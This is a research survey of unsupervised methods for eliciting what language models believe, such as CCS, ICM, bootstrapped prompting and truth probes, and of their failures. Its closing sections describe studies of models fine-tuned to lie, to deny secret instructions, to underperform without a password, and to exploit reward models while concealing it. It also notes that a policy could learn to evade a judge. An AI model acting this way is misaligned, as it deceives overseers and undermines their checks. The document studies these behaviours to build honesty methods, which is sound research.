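Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) built an early version of this search, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and recorded the model's activations at the last token of each version. The two activations differ both because the last words differ and because one version is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" activation, then did the same for the "No" versions.

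They then trained a probe to turn each adjusted activation into a probability that the statement is true. Write p⁺ for the probability it gives to the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

[ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + min( p⁺, p⁻ )².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, the consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.1))² = 0 and the confidence loss is 0.1² = 0.01.

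| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probe needs both loss terms because it could minimize the consistency loss alone by outputting 0.5 for every statement, and the confidence loss alone by labeling every statement false.

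Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change the loss, so CCS can separate true statements from false ones without showing which group is which. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the higher accuracy, which uses a small amount of information from the correct answers. They note that conjunctions could identify the groups in principle. If two claims fall in different groups, one of them is false, so whichever group contains "both claims are true" must be the false one.

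They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, common-sense questions and story endings. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

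One experiment came closer to separating what a model believes from what it writes. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. A series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, which weakens the evidence because the model may have been reacting to an unfamiliar format rather than imitating falsehoods. CCS also lost most of its advantage when the team read activations from the part of the model that produces the output.

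Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying. They also note that CCS works only if the model evaluates whether the statement it is given is true, and that nobody knows exactly when models do this.

### Searching the labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched over the labels themselves instead of the activations. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a list of claims and looks for the set of true and false labels with the highest score

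U = α × M − I.

M is the mutual predictability of the labels:

M = Σ log p( label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims ).

To compute each term, developers put all the other labelled claims in the prompt and read off the probability the model gives the remaining label. M is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can pick up from the examples. I is the number of contradictions between pairs of labels, and α, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between M and I.

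Suppose A is a horse and B is a cat, and the two claims are "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than A". The invented probabilities in the next table assume that the model has learned that horses are larger than cats and also tends to repeat whatever label it has just seen. Each contradiction counts twice in I because the sum covers each pair in both orders.

| "A is larger than B" | "B is larger than A" | Contradiction | Probability of each label given the other | M | U at α = 50 |
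|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | 0.95 | −0.10 | −7.1 |
| False | False | Yes | 0.95 | −0.10 | −7.1 |
| True | False | No | 0.90 | −0.21 | −10.5 |
| False | True | No | 0.30 | −2.41 | −120.4 |

Consistency rules out the first two labellings, because the animals differ in size and so exactly one claim must be true. Of the other two, the third row is more predictable given what the model knows about horses and cats. Unlike CCS, this method can tell true from false, because the model already knows what the words "True" and "False" mean.

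The two contradictory labellings have the highest scores in the table, so the penalty alone would not exclude them. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising U left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly.

With more claims, the labels help predict each other. In an example from Wen and colleagues, one pair of claims compares the harmlessness of lying and honesty, and another compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code. Labelling honesty as more harmless makes it easier to predict that correct code is more harmless too, because both labels fit the model's idea of harmlessness.

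### How the search runs

A list of 2,000 claims has more possible labellings than anyone could check, so ICM builds up a good one gradually. It starts by giving about eight claims random labels. At each step it picks a claim, most often one logically related to a claim already labelled, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels. If the new label contradicts an old one, ICM tries every consistent way of labelling the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score, so a correct new label can help correct an earlier mistake.

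The algorithm then keeps any change that raises U. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers U, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. The probability of keeping such a change is exp(Δ / T), where Δ is the change in U and T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls during the search. With the published settings, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 1% chance after 2,000 steps. ICM needed two to four steps per claim on average. When all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

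This version needs every labelled claim to fit in one prompt, which is impossible when each example is a conversation thousands of tokens long. For such data, Wen and colleagues replaced the prompt with fine-tuning. The model first labels every example. Developers then split the examples into several parts, keeping logically related ones together. For each part, they fine-tune a copy of the model on all the other parts and use it to relabel the remaining one. Where labels conflict, they keep the most confident prediction and change the related labels to match it. They then merge the new labels, train the model on them, and repeat the cycle.

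### How good are the labels?

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 base models on four tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether an answer to a question that invites a misconception is correct. In Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two replies. In the fourth task, it decides which of two blog posts a man wrote. Wen and colleagues chose this task because models are much better at it than people. The table compares models that learned from different labels.

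| Task | ICM labels | Ground-truth labels | Human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | See below | 77.0% | – |

Using ICM gave results within about a point of using ground-truth labels on every dataset that had them. On Alpaca, where the answer key is a majority vote of four people, ICM beat training on single human judgements by 2.5 points. On the blog posts, it did much better than both the five annotators, who were right about 60% of the time, and a model prompted with their labels. The CCS probe scored at least 10 points below ICM, even though Wen and colleagues used its best layer and the better of its two directions.

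These scores all measure accuracy, but another test bears more directly on belief. Wen and colleagues flipped some correct labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as the ICM labels. Models prompted with the ICM labels did substantially better than models prompted with the flipped set. Wen and colleagues suspect that this is because the ICM labels agree with the model's own understanding of the task. If so, many of the errors in the ICM labels are the model's own mistakes, which an honest model would also make.

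### An assistant trained from the labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the fine-tuning version of ICM label claims of the form "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" for 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it for reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model built from Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

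The reward model for Claude 4 Opus, a larger model, then scored the answers of both assistants. They did equally well on average, but the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores reflect that reward model's standards and combine helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so they can't show whether either assistant lied less.

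When both had 5,000 examples, the reward model based on human labels was more accurate on average than the one based on ICM. Its lead was clear on two difficult sets of questions, where it scored 66% and most of the others scored close to chance. ICM beat human labels when there were only 512 of them, by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

This result is more modest than the original because the advantage over human labels disappeared in the stronger model. In the version that Wen and colleagues released in June 2025, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reward model trained without human labels scored 75.0%, compared with 72.2% for the human-supervised one, and the resulting assistant won 60% of head-to-head comparisons.

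Wen and colleagues state that ICM can only bring out concepts that are already salient, meaning the model represents them strongly. They tested it on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, a preference the model had no way to infer, and ICM did no better than guessing. They can't rule out that the Llama models had seen some benchmark answers in pretraining, though the models' poor scores before elicitation make this less likely. They also note that people still have to describe the task and check that the model has interpreted it as intended.

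### Simpler methods that do almost as well

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of ICM matter, using the same four datasets and similar settings. Their simplest method put a few examples with random labels in the prompt before the question. This alone closed 53 to 93% of the gap between a model with no examples and a model prompted with many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one percentage point of its result with correct labels.

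A model given random labels learns what kind of question to expect and that it should reply "True" or "False", but not which answers are right. Much of the improvement in these tests therefore comes from getting the model to attempt the task at all.

Bootstrapped few-shot prompting adds a feedback loop:

1. Ask the model to label some examples with no help.
2. Put eight of these labels, half true and half false, in the prompt and have the model label a new batch.
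3. Use the new labels as examples in a longer prompt, with up to 128 of them.

The model's own first guesses are somewhat better than chance, so each round of bootstrapping gives it better examples to learn from. On GSM8K, accuracy stayed at or below about 61% with random labels and reached about 68% with correct labels. Two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of that gap. Combining bootstrapping with logical consistency closed 83 to 100% of the gap across the datasets, and the same combination closed 91 to 99% with fine-tuning instead of prompting.

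Mutual predictability, the main term in ICM's score, was not one of the ingredients. Bootstrapping may still increase it indirectly, because the model looks at the earlier labels when it chooses each new one. But searching for it explicitly seems to add little on these datasets, and it takes a lot of compute. Scoring one new label takes a separate run of the model for every label already in the set, so labelling 2,000 examples takes at least 2 million runs. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end chips to label 256 examples with ICM, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

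They also had trouble reproducing ICM, even with settings its authors confirmed. On Alpaca, the labels' accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Stopping at the peak would have avoided this, but a developer without correct labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

TruthfulQA has another problem. Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule for that dataset as "two different answers cannot both be true", but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in practice forces all answers with the same correct label to share a label. Suppose a question has four wrong answers in the dataset. The search must label all four true or all four false, so if the model recognises one as wrong, the other three are labelled correctly too. This leaked label information may account for part of the 90.9% in the table above.

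Fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around 10 points when the training set grew from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples. The unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to between 50 and 55%. Using one fixed set of labels throughout prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't help. Shrivastava and colleagues think that long training on correct labels teaches a model new things, whereas elicitation can only bring out what the model already has.

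They conclude that these datasets are an easy test because the classes are balanced, every question has a clear answer, and the correct answer is the most salient feature. They see no strong reason to expect simple methods to draw out knowledge that people lack. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made the datasets harder and found that no method worked reliably.

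### Coherence as regularisation

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why searches like these work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

log₂ p(y₁) + log₂ p(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

where each answer's probability depends on the answers before it. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. With its sign reversed, it is also the number of bits needed to write the set down using a code based on the model, so coherent answers are ones that compress well.

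The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set of individually most likely answers. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Everyone else splits evenly between mustard and other sauces on burgers, and between ketchup and other sauces on fries. For either food alone, mayonnaise is less likely than each alternative, at 30% against 35%. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, at 30% against 17.5% for each pair without mayonnaise.

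Mutual predictability differs from coherence in that it predicts each answer from all the others, not only the earlier ones. If 1% of people use two unusual sauces, always together, each choice predicts the other perfectly, so this pair has the highest possible mutual predictability, as the mayonnaise pair does. Coherence also counts the bits needed to encode the first choice, so the rare pair takes 6.6 bits and the mayonnaise pair 1.7.

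Qiu and colleagues treat coherence as a form of regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions that stops a learner from fitting accidents in its data. Their setting has N questions with known answers and many without. For any set of answers, the accuracy on all questions differs from the accuracy on the N known ones by at most

√( ( 2 × bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ) ) / 2N ),

with probability 1 − δ, where "bits" is the length of the set of answers under the code. With N at 1,000 and δ at 5%, a set that takes 10 bits to describe has an accuracy within about 11 points of its score on the known questions. For a set that takes 100 bits, the margin is about 32 points. If a short description fits the known answers, it is less likely to do so by luck.

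The length depends on the model that supplies the code, called the prior. Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible in KL divergence to the process that generates the correct answers. Because pretraining reduces a model's divergence from a huge sample of text, they argue that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice. This suggests that the supervision in label-free methods comes from the pretraining data, and that the search applies it to new questions.

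The argument makes several assumptions:

- The order of the answers must not matter. This holds for ideal Bayesian reasoning, but only roughly for a language model that reads examples in a prompt or trains on them in sequence.
- The proof about the prior applies to very unlikely, worst-case outcomes. Qiu and colleagues stress that the highest lower bound need not give the highest accuracy in ordinary cases, and they haven't compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation.
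- The theory has N known answers, but elicitation has none. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that searching for coherence under a pretrained model has the same result as using the known answers directly.

Another difficulty for building an honest model is that this theory counts an answer as correct if it matches the process that generated the data, which for a pretrained model is people writing text. If most people repeat a misconception, the theory gives no reason to expect the most coherent answers to avoid it. Responding to a related worry about conspiracy theories, Qiu and colleagues argue that most false but coherent stories conflict with the rest of a model's training data and so score poorly. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth.

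Their experiments are small, and they call them preliminary. In one, GPT-5 wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems, some honest and some deliberately "incorrect but convincing". A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then judged them. Individually, the deceptive solutions looked more probable to the small model than the honest ones. But when it read roughly five related solutions together, the honest ones made each other more predictable than the deceptive ones did. The small model could therefore tell them apart without being able to solve the problems, although the experiment tested only lies that GPT-5 had written on request.

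A second experiment supports using a base model as the prior. Qiu and colleagues took eight models that human users had rated and measured how coherent each model's answers to research questions were under different priors. As the priors got larger, coherence under base models came to match the ratings better than coherence under chat models did. User ratings are only a stand-in for truth, but the result suggests that a developer should elicit beliefs before post-training.

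A third experiment ran a coherence search on school mathematics problems with a 1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best rounds of each run averaged 45.9%, so here too accuracy peaked before the search ended. When nothing kept the answers close to the original model's, some runs collapsed into repetitive output.

### From verdicts to whole answers

CCS produces a probe, while ICM and bootstrapping produce labels for a fixed list of claims. But the KL penalty needs a reference model that gives a probability to every token of a long answer it has never seen. Turning the probe or labels into such a model takes two more stages of training.

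In the first stage, developers fine-tune the base model on the labelled claims so that it can judge new ones, as Wen and colleagues did in all their fine-tuning experiments. In the second stage, developers train a model to write answers that the judge approves. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning for this, which is risky for a reference model because the model could learn to lie in ways the judge misses.

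Selecting answers would be a gentler method, though none of these studies tried it for honesty. Developers would sample many answers from the base model, keep the ones the judge approves, and fine-tune on those. Suppose 30% of the sampled answers contain a lie and the judge is right 90% of the time. It keeps 90% of the honest answers and 10% of the dishonest ones, so dishonest answers make up 0.03 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 4.5%, of what remains.

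Longer answers make this more wasteful. If an answer contains ten claims and the judge checks each with 90% accuracy, an honest answer passes every check only 35% of the time, and an answer with one lie passes 4% of the time. The share of lies among approved answers stays the same, but the developer discards about two-thirds of the honest answers. Checking claims one by one also can't detect an answer that misleads by leaving something out.

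These figures assume that the judge makes random errors. Selection won't remove a kind of lie that the judge always approves.

A developer could also skip the second stage and multiply the base model's probability for each answer y by v(y), the judge's probability that y is honest. This gives a reference without any further training. In theory, penalising the policy for moving away from this reference has the same optimum as penalising it for moving away from the plain base model and adding β log v(y) to its reward. But the policy would then be trained directly against the judge, like the models that learned to get past a lie detector. A reference trained on selected samples avoids some of this pressure, because it learns only from answers written by the base model, which was not trained to fool the judge.

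Developers also have to choose what the labels measure. Comparing replies on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty at once, as Wen and colleagues did, could reward a helpful lie over an unhelpful truth. They suggest using ICM with written principles, where the model labels which of two replies better follows a given principle. For a reference model, the principle could be that a reply states only what its writer believes. The consistency rule would work as before, since two replies can't each be more honest than the other. People would still have to write the principle and check that the model applies it as intended, but they wouldn't have to judge whether any particular answer was honest.

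## When does a consistent answer differ from what the model believes?

A search for consistent answers can settle on any point of view that the model represents strongly, whether or not the model shares it. Someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth can answer hundreds of astronomy questions without contradicting themselves. In experiments, label-free methods have tracked an invented film critic's opinion, or a statement's political leaning, instead of what they were meant to judge. Their answers were still consistent, so a developer without an answer key would not have noticed the mistake.

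### Many points of view are consistent

CCS looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no property of the questions can meet this standard. Take any rule h that gives each question a 1 or a 0, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Both parts of the loss are then zero:

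[ h − (1 − (1 − h)) ]² = 0 and min( h, 1 − h )² = 0.

The rule could be "the answer is yes", "an astrologer would say yes" or "the question has an even number of letters". Twenty questions have about a million possible sets of yes-no answers, and each set has a perfect loss.

A real CCS probe can't represent most of these rules, because it can only use properties that the model's activations encode along a single direction. Which of those it learns depends on the prompt, the training algorithm and the model, and Farquhar and colleagues see no reason why any of these should favour truth. Burns has suggested that a model would contain few truth-like features, so developers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text.

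The most troublesome alternative to reporting the truth is reporting what a human would conclude, a distinction Christiano, Cotra and Xu drew in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI has read all of a company's records, including those of a subsidiary that hides a loss, while the auditors have seen only the main accounts. If someone asks whether the company made a profit, a system that reports the truth answers "no", and a system that reports what the auditors would conclude answers "yes". Both systems are consistent, and they agree on every question that people can check, so human-checked examples can't show which one a developer has built.

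ICM has the same gap, because the opinions of a committed ideologue predict one another well.

### Which group of answers is the true one?

CCS also can't show which group of answers is true, because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change its loss. When the answers are consistent, p⁺ + p⁻ = 1, so replacing every probability p with 1 − p swaps the two. A probe that is always wrong therefore has the same loss as one that is always right. Training can reach either one just as easily, because reversing the sign of a linear probe's weights and offset turns every output p into 1 − p.

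Inverting inconsistent answers can change the loss. If p⁺ and p⁻ are both 0.2, the loss is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, but if both are inverted to 0.8, it is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00. This difference is unrelated to truth, since the loss is simply lower for probes that call both versions false. Farquhar and colleagues removed this bias from the loss and proved that, with the corrected version, any probe can be transformed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss.

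Something besides the loss therefore has to identify which side is true. Checking conjunctions, as Burns and colleagues suggested, detects inverted answers but not the answers of a coherent person with false beliefs.

| Claim | Correct answers | Correct answers, inverted | A medieval astronomer's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon orbits the Earth | True | False | True |
| The Sun orbits the Earth | False | True | True |
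| Both of these claims are true | False | True | True |
| Do the answers respect "both"? | Yes | No | Yes |

A developer can also use a few known answers to identify which side of a probe corresponds to "true". Suppose a probe separates true from false statements with 80% accuracy, and the developer tests it on 11 questions with known answers and inverts it if it gets most of them wrong. If the probe's errors are independent, the developer chooses the right side about 99% of the time. But the developer can't tell from these questions whether the probe tracks what is true or what a human would conclude, because the two agree on all 11.

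### What the probes found

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether label-free methods go wrong in practice as well as in theory. They used three models, the largest of which was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS, they tried k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most and doesn't use consistency. They trained each kind of probe 50 times from different random starting points.

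The simplest experiment in "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" used prompts about whether film reviews were positive or negative, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes. Both versions of a question end with the same word, so a probe can't do this by detecting "Banana" alone. It has to detect a combination of answer and word, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed".

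The next experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or the reverse. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. Farquhar and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the probes only detected whether the word in the answer matched the word in Alice's opinion. An instruction-tuned model showed the same effect clearly only when the prompt repeated her view emphatically.

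A third version never stated Alice's opinion about the text. She identified the topics of several example texts, always giving the wrong answer for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, and the correct answer for the rest. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting points, so a developer who trained one probe would have had an almost even chance of getting Alice's answers.

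Ordinary changes in prompt wording also affected the probes' results. On TruthfulQA, probes trained on Chinchilla's activations did better when the prompt said to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. The effect was less consistent in the other models. If the probes were detecting what the model knows, this instruction should have made no difference.

CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than two independent methods with their accuracies would. In the original tests by Burns and colleagues, PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy, about a point below CCS. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a salient feature. Farquhar and colleagues think it suggests that the consistency requirement does little, and that both methods find whatever stands out most. The two readings are compatible, and they imply that these methods work when truth is the most salient feature of the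 questions, which a developer can't check without knowing the answers.

### Harder tests of label-free methods

Real questions don't have "Banana" added to them, so Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for features that cause problems in practice. They used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which judged each claim without writing out any reasoning.

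The team tested CCS, PCA and random probes, along with prompts that contained no examples, randomly labelled examples or bootstrapped ones. It used bootstrapping instead of ICM, which takes more compute. It also tried easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on easy labelled questions (here, simple size comparisons) and applies it to hard ones. To estimate the best result these methods could be expected to reach, the team also tested prompts and probes given correct labels.

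| Problem | Data | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Salient features | Pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems | A professor's answer, extra punctuation or a change of tense favours or marks one solution at random |
| Salient features | Fact-checked political statements | Political leaning varies independently of factual correctness |
| Salient features | Comments on news sites | The question is about one trait, such as sexual explicitness, but another, such as toxicity, also varies |
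| Imbalanced training data | Sequences of ten computer commands, safe or malicious | 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples are safe |
| Imbalanced training data | Solutions to school mathematics problems | Between 0% and 100% of the training examples are correct |
| Impossible questions | Mathematics solutions mixed with political opinions | The opinions have no correct answer |

Salient features can lead the methods to answer a different question from the one asked, even when the prompt states the question clearly. The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. On the political statements, every method did well when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing. When the prompt asked whether it was factually correct, every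 method except ensembles of PCA probes still tracked political leaning more closely than truth. When the prompt asked whether the news comments were sexually explicit, the answers matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness, except with bootstrapped prompts.

**Imbalanced data.** If every training claim is correct, all the "Yes" versions are true and all the "No" versions are false. CCS and PCA subtract each group's average activation, which should then remove the difference between true and false claims along with the effect of the words "Yes" and "No". Both methods did much worse on mathematics when every training solution was correct. But they did as well as with balanced data, or better, when every solution was wrong, although the same argument applies.

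The command sequences are closer to what a developer might face, since examples of real attacks are rare. Canavan and colleagues scored the methods by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. CCS had reached 0.75 on the smaller model with balanced data. The label-free methods did poorly on this task even with balanced data, and Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to salient features such as answer length.

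**Impossible questions.** An ideal method would give high scores to correct mathematics, low scores to incorrect mathematics and intermediate scores to political opinions. To test this, the team calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from within the mathematics questions. This share would be 50% if both kinds of question had the same distribution of scores, and nearly 100% if all the opinions had the same intermediate score. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If both kinds of question have the same average score, 60% means the mathematics scores are spread only about 1.2 times as widely as the political ones.

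Some of the probes had learned to tell mathematics from politics, which is easier in this dataset than it would be in a more natural mixture. Bootstrapping instead ended up labelling all politically liberal answers as correct, according to Canavan and colleagues. Each round took its examples from the previous one, so a slight initial leaning could grow into a firm rule.

The scores for the label-free probes are also somewhat inflated. Like Burns and colleagues, Canavan and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the direction that gave each probe the higher score, so no probe could score below 0.5. A developer who had to guess the direction of a probe with a reported AUROC of 0.75 would get 0.25 half of the time.

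### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues first tried combining CCS with easy-to-hard generalisation by training one probe on both unlabelled hard questions and labelled easy ones. They hoped that CCS would find the salient features and that the easy questions would rule out the wrong ones.

They also combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the main PCA directions. In one version, they inverted each new probe unless it agreed with the rest of the group on more than half of the examples. In another, they gave more weight to probes that did better on the easy questions.

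These methods sometimes beat the simpler ones, but not reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided political leaning on the fact-checked statements but not toxicity on the news comments. Like a single probe, a vote among probes can go wrong by picking up an irrelevant feature, since errors add up if most of the probes pick up a little of the same one. Using easy questions can also fail, because features that don't matter on them can matter on hard ones.

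Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, so the fine-tuned version of ICM might do better. They also didn't consider a model that deliberately interferes with the search. They worry most that failures could go undetected, because label-free methods are most useful where nobody has the answers to check them against. For example, a developer might use one to look for AI systems that break the law in ways people don't notice. If the method tracked the wrong feature, the developer might find out only after serious harm. A reference model trained on the same labels would pass this error on to every model trained with it as an anchor.

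### Do truth directions carry over?

If truth had one direction in a model's activations, developers could avoid part of this problem by finding that direction on questions with known answers and using it on all others. Burns and colleagues found some support for a shared direction. A CCS probe trained only on shop reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, about the same as probes trained on each dataset separately.

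More recent tests found sharper limits. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on correctly labeled statements at every layer of four small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The statements ranged from simple facts about cities to arithmetic with three operations. The main results come from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

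Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar sentences from the fourth layer on. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on sentences with "not", such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They classified the true ones as false and the false ones as true, even though their training labels were right. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

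Probes failed in a different way when tested on harder questions than they were trained on. One task was to judge whether exactly two cities in a list are in a given country. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model represented the answer for the longer lists, but along a different direction. In arithmetic, probes trained on problems with one operation did much worse on problems with two, and worse still on problems with three.

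Poulis and colleagues found that the prompt also mattered. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one for the fact alone. The question also helped some probes generalise. Those trained on arithmetic with two operations did poorly on city facts without the question but scored 0.96 with it. This fits Burns and colleagues' warning that a probe can find truth only when the model is evaluating whether a statement is true.

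These probes are trained to identify correct answers, which a model may not believe. Poulis and colleagues also read only the last token of each prompt, and their harder statements were longer, so length may explain part of the drop. Still, they had trouble with layers, prompts and difficulty even with correct labels for training. A developer without labels would have the same trouble and wouldn't know when a direction had stopped working.

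### Models that lie

None of these tests involved a model that says something it believes is false. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied such cases at Anthropic, using Claude models in five settings. It defined a lie as a statement the model believes is false, whether or not the model means to mislead anyone. Evidence of belief included the model answering the same question correctly when it was under no pressure to lie. Methods could not train on labelled examples from the five settings, but they could use examples of honesty on unrelated subjects.

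| Setting | Why the model gives a false answer | Result of the honesty methods |
|---|---|---|
| Role with a motive | The prompt gives it a role, such as campaign worker, with a reason to lie | About 80% honest or better |
| Harmful user | The user implies a plan to misuse the answer | About 80% honest or better |
| Secret instruction | Fine-tuned to follow encrypted instructions and deny it | About 80% honest or better |
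| Password | Fine-tuned to do mathematics badly without a password | Recovered 58% of its performance |
| Hidden goal | Fine-tuned to exploit flaws in reward models and conceal this | 36% honest with fine-tuning, 10% with prompting |

Before fine-tuning, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. This rose to 52% after they were fine-tuned on conversations in which the system prompt encourages deception but the assistant answers honestly. In one, the system prompt tells a car-repair adviser to play down safety problems, and the assistant admits this when the user asks about deceptive instructions. Adding a prompt that asks for complete honesty raised the average to 65%.

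These settings were chosen to provoke lies, so the rates would presumably be better on ordinary questions. If we used these rates in the earlier worked example, with β at 0.5, the trained policy would lie 95% of the time with the original model as its reference and 80% of the time with the improved one.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect the lies. Asking the model whether a quoted transcript contained false statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and asking it after honesty fine-tuning gave 0.88, the best result of any method. Probes did less well in preliminary tests, even with labelled training data. One trained on honest and dishonest instructions, using the same set-up as an earlier study, scored about 0.70 on lies told in role-play, compared with the 0.96 reported in that study for a different model. Changing the layer and token raised the score to 0.82, but probes still did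 poorly on the model with a hidden goal, and the team dropped them.

Simply asking the model worked, which is encouraging for elicitation because it shows that a model trained to lie in one context can still judge the lie correctly in another. The success may also reflect a weakness of the test. The team trained the models to tell particular lies, not to defend them whenever someone asked, and put little effort into building models that would. A model that lied consistently across contexts could defeat both this method and any search for consistent answers.

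The team also tried to give the model a separate honest character that a tag in the prompt switched on. The character did no better than ordinary honesty fine-tuning and still lied sometimes. Training the assistant to lie while the character was honest didn't separate them either. These results are evidence against adding an honesty tag late in training, but the team didn't test tags that a model has seen since pretraining.

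In the password setting, it isn't clear that the model has a single belief. Wang and colleagues had the model write the user's next message after a solution, and it reported an error after 77% of wrong solutions and 40% of correct ones. They accept that the model may believe different things in different contexts, none of which is its "real" belief. A search for the most consistent answers would return one set even if the model had no single belief.

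### Honest, consistent and wrong

An answer can also match what the model believes without being well founded. A forum study, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, imagines a user in 1543 asking a chatbot trained on church texts whether Copernicus is right. If the chatbot finds his theory plausible but denies it to please a clergyman, it is dishonest. If it denies the theory because it trusts the Pope, it is honest, but it hasn't weighed the astronomical evidence. A label-free method that recovered the second answer would have worked as intended, and the resulting reference model would be honest.

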